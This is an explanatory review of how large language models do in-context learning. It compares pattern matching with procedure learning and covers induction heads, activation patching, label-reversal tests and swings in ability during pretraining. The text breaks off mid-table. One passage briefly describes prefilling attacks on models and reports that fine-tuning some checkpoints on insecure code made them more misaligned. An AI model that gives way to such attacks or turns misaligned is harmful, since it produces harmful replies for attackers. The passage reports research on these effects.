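# Pattern matching versus procedure learning as explanations of in-context learning in large language models

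## What is in-context learning, and what are the two explanations of it?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task shown in its prompt without any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The prompt usually shows the task through a few worked examples, like this:

```
The train was late again -> bar
My sister got the job -> foo
The cake came out perfectly -> foo
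Somebody scratched my car -> bar
The train was early for once ->
```

The expected continuation is "foo". The model could not have learned in training that "foo" goes with good news, because the pairing exists only in this prompt. If the two labels were swapped throughout, the right answer would be "bar". Gao and Gao (2026) study prompts of this form in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Each line with both an input and an output is a demonstration, and the unfinished line is the query. A prompt with k demonstrations is called "k-shot", so this one is 4-shot.

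Researchers disagree about how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. One explanation is that it finds the demonstrations that resemble the query and reuses their labels. The other is that it extracts a rule from the demonstrations, such as "good news is foo", and applies it to the query. Both methods can produce "foo" on this prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

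### A narrow and a broad sense

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the term "in-context learning" into general use with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They described two nested loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text changes the model's weights and gives it a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, runs within a single text while the weights stay fixed. A "zero-shot" prompt has only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt adds one demonstration, and a "few-shot" prompt for GPT-3 typically had between 10 and 100 demonstrations. They say in a footnote that all these terms are neutral on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from training. Usage has since drifted, and practitioners often reserve "in-context learning" for cases where the model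 appears to learn something new, according to *The Prompt Report* (2024).

In-context learning can also mean, much more broadly, all of the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Later words are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures this improvement by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token less probability. The paper calls this measure the "in-context learning score", though "token-loss difference" is plainer and harder to confuse with the narrow sense. Olsson and colleagues admit that their choice of the two positions was somewhat arbitrary.

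Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use a very broad definition in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. A task involves in-context learning whenever the best possible predictor with access to the whole history does better than the best possible predictor with access to only the current item and its position. This includes working out what a pronoun refers to, following an instruction and extending a time series. The simplest case is a memory task in which the model must repeat an item after a delay. Few-shot prompts are a narrow subset in which the same relation holds between each input and its output.

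Much of the dispute depends on which sense of in-context learning a researcher has in mind. A model that can only copy names forward will predict the late chapters of a long novel better than the early ones, because the characters' names repeat. This is in-context learning in the broad sense, and copying explains it completely. But copying doesn't explain how a model uses four labelled sentences to label a fifth. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, attribute contradictory findings in the field to this ambiguity. Some studies test benchmark tasks that may have leaked into the training data, while others test whether a model can repeat a sequence of tokens. They argue that repeating a sequence is a prerequisite for the benchmark tasks, but that several steps lie between the two. The choice between pattern matching and procedure learning matters most for the narrow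 sense, in which the model is given input-output pairs followed by a query.

### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, which split their input into tokens and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer adds its output to it, so each layer's input is the sum of that original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

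Each layer has two kinds of parts. One, the MLP, works on each position separately. The other consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query vector *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.) For the current position *i* and each position *j* up to it, the head computes

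$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product is large when the query and key vectors point the same way. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the queries and keys determine *where* the information comes from, and the values separately determine *what* information moves.

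In the foo/bar prompt, suppose an earlier head has written "bad news" or "good news" into the stream at each label. At the final arrow, a later head could then have a query that encodes "good news" and keys that encode the type of news before each label. The head would attend to the two positions that hold "foo", and its values would carry the identity of that label to the output.

### How researchers test what a part does

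To test whether a model's answer depends on an attention head, researchers change something inside the model and measure the answer again. Seeing which positions the head attends to is not enough to show that the answer depends on it.

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Since zero has no special meaning inside a network, many researchers prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. If every prompt in the set is a list of English sentences with arrows, the component can still convey that the text is English and has arrows, but not which label this particular prompt attached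 to good news.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which ones carry this information. For in-context learning, a natural pair is a prompt and a copy with "foo" and "bar" swapped.

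Patching shows different things depending on the direction of copying between a prompt on which the model behaves correctly and a corrupted one on which it does not. Patching from the correct run into the corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If the third needs only one of them, corrupting A alone does not break the behaviour, because B still works. Real models contain such backups, so a head that matters can look dispensable in an ablation. Patching also does not reveal how the model processes whatever the two prompts share, so an experiment that only exchanges labels will find the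 parts that handle labels but miss the parts that classify sentences.

### Pattern matching and procedure learning

Pattern matching means answering by finding earlier parts of the prompt that resemble the current one and reusing what followed them. Write the demonstrations as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query as $x_q$. A pure pattern matcher gives each demonstration a weight $w_i$, larger the more $x_i$ resembles $x_q$, with the weights adding up to one, and predicts

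$$P(y \mid x_q) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w_i$$

A pattern matcher's answer depends on how it measures resemblance. If it counts shared words, the closest line to "The train was early for once" is "The train was late again", so it answers "bar". If it compares meanings, the closest lines are the ones about the cake and the job, so it answers "foo". A pattern matcher can therefore be crude or quite sophisticated. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) formalises two crude ones. One ignores the inputs and predicts from how often each output has occurred, and the other copies the output of the nearest input. None of these pattern matchers can give an answer that is missing from the demonstrations.

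Procedure learning means extracting from the prompt a rule or method that can be applied to new inputs, even when their answers aren't in the prompt. In the notation of *The Curse of CoT* (2025), the same function *f* satisfies $y_i = f(x_i)$ for every demonstration and applies to the query $x_q$, so the model has to find *f* and compute $f(x_q)$. For example, a prompt might demonstrate a made-up operation ☆ with 3 ☆ 5 = 16, 2 ☆ 4 = 12 and 1 ☆ 6 = 14. A model that learns that ☆ doubles the sum will answer 18 for 7 ☆ 2, but a pure pattern matcher can't, because it can only repeat one of the answers in the prompt.

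A few examples always fit many rules, so a full definition also has to say which rule the evidence favours. Ozelim and Zenil count this as part of the difficulty of the whole question, since most benchmarks supply a right answer and no account of what the examples license. Their own remedy is to list every program up to a certain length for a very small computer, about 86 million of them, and give each program *p* the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length, so that shorter programs count for more. Programs that produce the same outputs for the same inputs share a behaviour *b*, whose weight *w(b)* is the sum of theirs. Given examples *E*, the probability of output *s* is then

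$$P(s \mid x_q, E) = \frac{\sum_{b \text{ fits } E,\; b(x_q)=s} w(b)}{\sum_{b \text{ fits } E} w(b)}$$

This method discards every behaviour that contradicts the examples and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. As Ozelim and Zenil note, it gives the best possible prediction only if programs really come with those weights. A model is not irrational just because it prefers other rules. The method also gives "inferring the rule" an exact meaning, which the phrase usually lacks.

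### The range between them

Few real prompts call for pure copying or pure rule-finding. The cases in between form a rough range.

| What the model does | Example | What the prompt has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a token | "Granny Susie" earlier in the text, then "Granny" | The answer, after an identical token |
| Matches on meaning | The foo/bar prompt | The answer, after something similar |
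| Recalls a known task | cat → Katze, owl → Eule, dog → | An indication of which task it is |
| Combines known tasks | cat → KATZE, owl → EULE, dog → | An indication of which tasks, in which order |
| Learns a new mapping | 3 ☆ 5 = 16, 2 ☆ 4 = 12, 7 ☆ 2 = | The mapping itself |
| Carries out a multi-step method | Geometry problems with worked solutions | A sequence of steps to adapt |

The Granny example comes from *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026). Even in this example, a model could arrive at "Susie" in two ways, by searching the prompt or by using an association between the two words stored in training. The search is done by an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar circuits also work when the earlier token is only close in meaning, in which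 case the same mechanism would also apply to the second row.

Demonstrations may only identify a task the model already knows, which fits neither pattern matching nor procedure learning. When a prompt gives two word pairs and asks for the German for "dog", the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has nothing to reuse. The model also doesn't extract a method of translation from the pairs, because it could translate before it read them. Researchers call this task recognition and contrast it with task learning, where the mapping comes from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues raised the possibility of task recognition at the start. They placed recognition and learning from scratch on a spectrum and thought that a model's place on it may vary from task to task. They guessed that models probably learn on the spot to unscramble words or use invented ones, while translation must come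 from training.

The categories in the lower half of the table aren't sharply separated either. Adding and doubling are both familiar operations, so ☆ could be classed as combining known tasks, with only the combination being new. It is hard to think of a mapping that a person could learn from three examples but couldn't break into familiar parts. Lampinen and colleagues make a distinction that is easier to apply, between piecewise and unitary functions. A model can store a piecewise function, such as the arbitrary rule that dogs are 1 and cats are 2, as a list and look up the answer. A unitary function, such as "the capital of", needs a fresh computation for each new input.

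Checking whether the answer occurs in the prompt is not enough either. In one task that Niu and colleagues designed, each demonstration is a string of random tokens followed by, say, its second token. The answer to the query is always in the prompt, but searching for similar strings won't find it, so the model needs the rule "take the second token".

The last row uses a different kind of demonstration. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) use triples of a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and the model writes its own chain before it answers. They describe the dispute in nearly the same terms as the two definitions above. What they call the retrieval hypothesis holds that extra demonstrations help because the model can find and reuse those most like the query. Their own view is that reasoning tasks depend on "extracting and reusing *procedures*, not merely matching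 surface patterns".

### One computation under two descriptions

Other researchers draw the distinction differently. Niu and colleagues contrast memorising the training data with executing a symbolic algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports an unresolved debate over whether transformers run a known statistical algorithm on the demonstrations or pick up the structure of the demonstrations without any algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. It also recalls an older debate in which critics of machine learning contrasted mere pattern recognition with how humans build models of the world.

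*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "parrots", which repeat patterns in the prompt, with "intelligence", which infers functions from it. One of the paper's prompts is a list of arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by 68 − 60. A parrot would output 4, while a model that does the subtraction would output 8. The example separates the paper's two categories better than it separates pattern matching from procedure learning. The parrot has to do more than copy, because 4 is not among the earlier answers and can only come from extending the sequence. And the model that outputs 8 may have learned nothing from the prompt, because subtraction is a known task.

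These oppositions are not equivalent, as is clearest from how papers cite Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. Chung and colleagues cite it as the pattern-matching view, Wen and colleagues cite it to describe what parrots do, and Niu and colleagues cite it as the view that in-context learning is a symbolic algorithm. The text supports both readings, since it describes induction heads as "a simple algorithm" and also as a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" kind of pattern completion. Gao and Gao likewise conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval, with no step that resembles fitting a rule, yet call that retrieval an algorithm.

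A model can match patterns by following a procedure, such as searching for a match and then copying what followed it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) sorts explanations of in-context learning by level, with circuits for pattern matching and example reuse at one level, and gradient descent or kernel regression (both standard ways of fitting data) at another. Kernel regression predicts a new output by averaging the old outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input. This is the pattern-matching formula given earlier, and it is very nearly what an attention head computes. An account of the circuit and an account of the statistics can therefore both be right about the same model on the same prompt.

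The two explanations disagree about where the model's method comes from. Under pattern matching, an induction head runs the same search for every prompt. The model learned that search in training, and the prompt supplies only the tokens to search through. Under procedure learning, the demonstrations determine which method the model applies, so different demonstrations would have produced a different method. Recall of a known task is harder to classify, because the demonstrations select a method that the model learned in training. An answer that appears nowhere in the prompt is therefore good evidence against pure lookup, but weak evidence that the model learned anything from the examples.

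## What does a model do when the surface pattern and the task disagree?

On most prompts, as on the foo/bar prompt, the explanations predict the same answer, so more prompts of the same kind can't distinguish them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, points out that two models can agree on every input and still do very different computations. A useful test needs a prompt on which the explanations predict different answers.

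### Tests that separate the explanations

The table gives the predictions for a model that does only one of the three things. A real model may do a mixture.

| Test | Pattern matching | Recall of a known task | Procedure learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels (each demonstration gets a random label) | Accuracy falls to chance | Little change | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Reversed labels | Reversed answers | Ordinary answers | Reversed answers |
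| Meaningless labels, such as foo and bar | Works | Fails | Works |
| Answer absent from the prompt | Fails | Works if the task is known | Works |
| Rare tokens | Works for exact matches | Gets worse | Works |
| Misleading repetition (every demonstration has the same answer, the query a different one) | Repeats the answer | Gives the correct answer | Depends on which rule the model extracts |
| Inputs unlike the examples | Gets worse as resemblance falls | Works if the inputs suit the known task | Works |
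| An internal vector, moved to a prompt without demonstrations | No effect | The model does the known task | The model does the new task |

Reversing the labels in a prompt can rule out pure recall, but it can't distinguish learning a rule from copying the label of the most similar review, since both would reverse the model's answers. Asking for an answer that appears nowhere in the examples can rule out pure matching, but the model may still be recalling the answer from training. The most informative prompt would therefore combine this kind of missing answer with an unfamiliar task.

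A model's response to misleading repetition is hard to interpret. Suppose that every demonstration is an algebra problem with the answer 83, and that the answer to the query is 16. "Solve for a" fits all the demonstrations, but so does "always answer 83", which is a much shorter rule. Ozelim and Zenil's weighting by program length would favour the shorter rule. A model that answers 83 may have copied a token, or it may have inferred a reasonable rule that the experimenter didn't intend.

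### Confounds

Leaked test data can make memorisation look like in-context learning. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared models' performance on datasets released before and after their training data was collected. On the newer datasets, models were much less likely to do better than always giving the most common label. Niu and colleagues cite a study that found contamination levels between 1% and 45% across popular benchmarks. Reversing the labels gives some protection because a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong, but the inputs may still have appeared in its training data.

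A model can also use the frequency and recency of labels in the prompt while ignoring the inputs. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt or appeared near its end. In one case, three quarters of the demonstrations were positive but the last was negative, and the model predicted negative nearly 90% of the time. Accuracy was often lower with one demonstration than with none, because the model repeated that demonstration's label. Experimenters need to both balance the labels and vary their order to control for these biases.

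*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse, includes an algebra task whose prompt has nine problems with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a query whose correct answer is 39. A model that copies the latest answer gets the query wrong, but one that copies the most frequent answer gets it right, so success on this task doesn't show that the model did any algebra. Larger versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models of the time did worse on the task, larger versions of PaLM did better, and GPT-4 was almost perfect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested three models that reason before they answer, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, on this task and a similar one about bets, and found mostly near-perfect accuracy.

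### Reversed labels and model size

The best-known conflict test is from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used six two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews, with 16 demonstrations per class in each prompt. They swapped an increasing share of the demonstration labels but left the test labels unchanged, so a low score means that the model followed the prompt. With every demonstration label swapped, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0%.

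The large models of the time mostly followed the reversed labels, which lowered their accuracy measured against the original labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed and often stayed at or above chance, as if the labels still had their usual meaning. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow the reversed labels, and the tuned versions of PaLM never scored meaningfully below chance. Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless.

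The conclusion that large models follow reversed labels and small ones don't is partly circular. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance accuracy, and Wei and colleagues counted all of them as "small" because they behaved alike. The comparison within PaLM is better evidence, since its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and method.

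Later work found that smaller models also follow wrong labels, though only partly. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, demonstrations from 14 datasets in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. Its average accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 65.5% with correct labels. On tasks with more than two classes, the model chose the specific wrong label used in the demonstrations twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start, so its errors were not just due to confusion.

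Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they "cannot flip their labels". The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are more useful. With eight demonstrations of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed. The reversed examples cancelled the labels' usual meaning without replacing it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

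The effect of size has reappeared in recent models that take images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL family, from 2 to 235 billion parameters, with up to 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations helped more when the image contradicted what the model would expect from training than on simpler questions in the same format, especially for the 32 and 235 billion parameter models.

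Taken together, these results are strong evidence against pure recall, at least in larger models. They don't favour procedure learning over matching.

### Swings during training

All of these experiments tested finished models. Wen and colleagues instead followed models through pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They used two families of open models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), because the developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OLMo3 has hundreds of checkpoints, while Wen and colleagues had just over 40 for Apertus, so changes can be tracked in much finer detail in OLMo3.

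Three of their six main tests pit a pattern against a task in the demonstrations:

| Test | Example demonstrations | Query | "Parrot" answer | "Intelligence" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers | Film reviews with swapped labels | A positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |

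The prompt with answers 1, 2, 3 and a correct fourth answer of 8 is a shortened example of the last test. The actual prompts have 32 demonstrations, so the pattern continues with 33. For each query, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers instead of letting the model write freely, so a badly formatted reply couldn't count as an error. They averaged every result over four random draws of the demonstrations.

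The words "parrot" and "intelligence" mean nearly opposite things in different rows. With reversed answers, the "parrot" answer is recalled from training despite the prompt, and the "intelligent" answer is learned from the demonstrations. With repeated or successive answers, the "parrot" answer follows the prompt too closely, by copying or extending a sequence, and the "intelligent" answer comes from arithmetic the model already knew. None of the three tests requires the model to learn a new procedure.

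On the successive-answers test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such jumps "mode-hopping" and found them in both model families and on all six tests. The other three tests use claims that sound true but aren't, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and lists of harmless facts about a historical figure whom the model has to identify. On the last, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about him still swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

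Larger models gave the "intelligent" answer more often. OLMo3-7B scored near 0% throughout its training on a letter-counting test with repeated answers, while OLMo3-32B often got past the repetition but could suddenly fall back into it. But larger models also use more computation per training token. When the researchers compared models trained with equal computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

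A checkpoint that did badly on one set of reversed reviews did not reliably do badly on others, which is evidence against a single "mode" that applies to the whole model. The correlation between SST-2 and IMDB, two standard sets of film reviews, was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic classification was close to zero. Results on paraphrased versions of the same dataset were correlated. Wen and colleagues suspect that surface cues explain the difference, since IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more obviously happy or sad words. Correlations were higher in the larger models, but still usually low.

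### Are the swings real?

Wen and colleagues tried to rule out three more mundane explanations. One is that all scores fluctuate during training. They ran ten ordinary benchmarks on the same checkpoints and found the scores stable. This is reassuring, but some benchmarks fluctuate much more than others. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found little variation between checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and a lot on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. More importantly, an ordinary benchmark doesn't have a strong second answer competing with the correct one, so a small change inside the model could leave its score the same and still change which answer the model gives on a conflict test.

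Another possibility is that the swings come from the metric. Accuracy is all-or-nothing, so a tiny change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers therefore also plotted P(correct) − P(incorrect), and the swings remained. This excludes tiny changes in probability, but not modest changes in the underlying scores. If only two answers matter, and ℓ is the logit of the correct one minus the logit of the other, then

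$$P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{incorrect}) = \tanh(\ell/2)$$

A shift in ℓ from 2 to −2 moves this measure from 0.76 to −0.76. Since all 494 arithmetic queries have the same pattern answer, 33, anything that makes 33 slightly more likely can flip the model's answer on many of them at once. A plot of ℓ itself would show how much the model changed between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens.

The remaining possible cause is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It might be bouncing between nearby solutions, so that a score depends on exactly which step the checkpoint comes from. To check, the researchers restored an OLMo3-32B checkpoint with its optimiser settings and trained it for one more step. The probabilities barely changed, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. These results make step-to-step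 jitter an unlikely cause. They are weaker evidence against slower drift, because the checkpoints are 20 billion training tokens apart and a single step covers only a tiny part of that.

Some evidence also suggests that the scores measure something that persists through further training. Wen and colleagues picked one OLMo3-32B checkpoint that did well across their tests (4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (4.9 trillion), then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% for robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and has the model continue it. The earlier checkpoint also beat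 the final checkpoints from pre-training and from the stage after it.

That is a surprisingly large benefit from some toy prompts, but the evidence comes from a handful of checkpoints in a single training run, and the two main ones were chosen for being extreme. The effects of further training can also vary erratically from one checkpoint to another. When the researchers fine-tuned various checkpoints on insecure code, some became more misaligned in general and others became slightly safer.

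### Do circuits compete for capacity?

Wen and colleagues propose that because a model has limited capacity, circuits that do the task must compete with shallower circuits from early in training, and that the latest stretch of training data may determine which ones prevail.

The limited-capacity explanation draws on *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which compares a model to someone packing a knapsack, who has to choose which items are worth the space. A small change in the model's size or its mixture of training data can suddenly make a whole dataset worth learning. This makes abrupt changes plausible, but the result comes from different models and mixtures. OLMo3 is a single model, and its developers shuffled its training data randomly, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar. It isn't obvious why one stretch would favour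 shallow circuits and the next would undo this.

The best support comes from a small experiment in which Wen and colleagues continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three different subsets of data. Random data produced the usual swings on the successive-answers test. Data chosen to encourage the pattern kept the model following the pattern, and data chosen to encourage the task kept it doing the task. The choice of data can therefore influence which one the model follows, at least on this test and from this checkpoint. The experiment doesn't show that separate circuits compete for capacity within the model.

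The researchers did not trace any circuits in this study. The May 2026 version described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", a phrase the September paper drops. The researchers also looked for internal measures of complexity that track the swings. Even after they picked the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were only 0.35 to 0.56, and a random baseline with its best layer picked the same way reached 0.4.

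*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces the parts behind this kind of competition in much smaller models, two-layer transformers trained to label handwritten characters. Each prompt had two labelled characters and a query. The researchers swapped the two labels so that the prompt contradicted the pairings from training. Early in training, the model followed the prompt. Later, it relied on the pairings stored in its weights, although it still needed the right label to be somewhere in the prompt.

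The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts. As the behaviour reversed, the attention heads in the second layer stayed almost the same while the first layer changed. Singh and colleagues also found that the first strategy developed faster because the second was slowly forming alongside it. These findings support the general idea that strategies compete, but count against the idea that two separate circuits take turns. The model also made a single gradual transition, unlike the repeated jumps in OLMo3.

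### What the output can't show

A model that answers wrongly on a conflict test may still have computed part of the right answer before later attention heads overrode it. Halawi and colleagues read GPT-J's intermediate answers with the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream after a middle layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. When the prompt contained wrong labels, the middle layers were more accurate than the final output. Removing everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% with wrong labels and lowered it by only about 1.5 points with correct ones. In a separate test, they removed five attention heads that copied wrong labels from similar demonstrations, which closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels.

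*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger effect than Halawi and colleagues found. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and the query described a dog, six models chose "dog" at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. The model may have reached the correct answer and then discarded it, but because every query in this measurement was about a dog, a constant lean towards the word "dog" in the middle layers would have produced the same figure. Halawi and colleagues used balanced datasets and corrected for such leanings, which makes their smaller effect more convincing.

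A right answer can also be misleading, since the model may simply have missed the pattern. One task in *Inverse Scaling* asks the model to continue A, B, A, B and then break the pattern. Nearly all models did badly, but the smallest ones in most families did slightly better than many larger ones, possibly because they were worse at noticing the pattern.

The 0% score at 2.19 trillion tokens still has at least two possible explanations. OLMo3-32B may have stopped doing the subtraction on these prompts, or its middle layers may have computed the right answer before a later head raised the score for 33 above it. A general loss of arithmetic is unlikely because the model's scores on ordinary maths problems stayed stable. Applying the logit lens to the three neighbouring checkpoints would take little compute and would be a first step in telling the two explanations apart.

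## How do induction heads work, and how much do they explain?

Researchers understand the induction head better than any other component that copies from a prompt. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 when they reverse-engineered small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. It depends on a head in an earlier layer to prepare the prompt for it.

### The two-head circuit

Suppose the prompt is this:

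```
violet tram amber kite violet
```

The best guess for the next word is "tram", because that is what followed "violet" the first time. To copy it, a head at the last position has to attend to "tram", which is relevant only because of the word before it. A single head can't take that word into account because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, it computes each attention score from only the two positions it is comparing. This is why ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads.

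The earlier head, a previous-token head, supplies the missing information by attending from every position to the one before it and copying that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 then holds both "tram" and the fact that "violet" came before it. The induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the stored identities of the preceding tokens, so the query for "violet" matches the key at position 2.

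Here are the attention weights if a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0 (both numbers are invented):

| Position | Token | Mark | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | tram | violet | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | amber | tram | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | kite | amber | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | violet | kite | 0 | 0.017 |

The weight on "tram" is $e^4/(e^4+4) \approx 0.93$. The head's values carry each token's own identity, not the mark, so the head mostly raises the logit of "tram". Suppose the head adds five times each token's attention weight to that token's logit, and the vocabulary has only ten words, all equally likely without the head. The probability of "tram" then rises from 10% to 92%.

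If a word has had two different successors, the head splits its attention between them. With the same numbers, "tram" and "kite" in "violet tram amber violet kite amber violet" each get a weight of 0.48 and a probability of about 36%. Their combined probability, 73%, is lower than the 92% for a single successor, although the model has seen more evidence.

Some models get the same result in a different way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a "pointer-arithmetic" version in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the next position.

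Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well this description fits real heads in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention pattern of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating that head this avoided. For the previous-token head, it avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. These rules therefore leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a tiny model.

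### The induction score

Larger models have too many interacting parts for anyone to read the circuit off the weights, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a sequence of *N* random tokens twice over. Random tokens matter here because no association from training can help predict them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the score of a head by averaging its attention over the second copy:

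$$S = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. For example, the token at position *N* + 1 first occurred at position 1, so the head should attend to the next position, 2. A perfect induction head scores 1. With *N* = 1,000, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a high-scoring head in each of eight small open models. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 expected by chance on the paper's version of the test. But the score measures only where a head attends on random text, not what it does on ordinary prompts or how much the model depends on it.

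### The jump during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tried to determine how much induction heads explain, using 34 models that ranged from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" in the broad sense and measured it by the token-loss difference.

In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from below 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. (A nat is a unit of loss. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability.) Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the jump made a visible bump in the overall training loss. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models' predictions changed in two ways that copying would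 produce. They became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which the text repeats, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

The paper has six lines of evidence:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Compared when induction heads and the jump appeared | All sizes above one layer |
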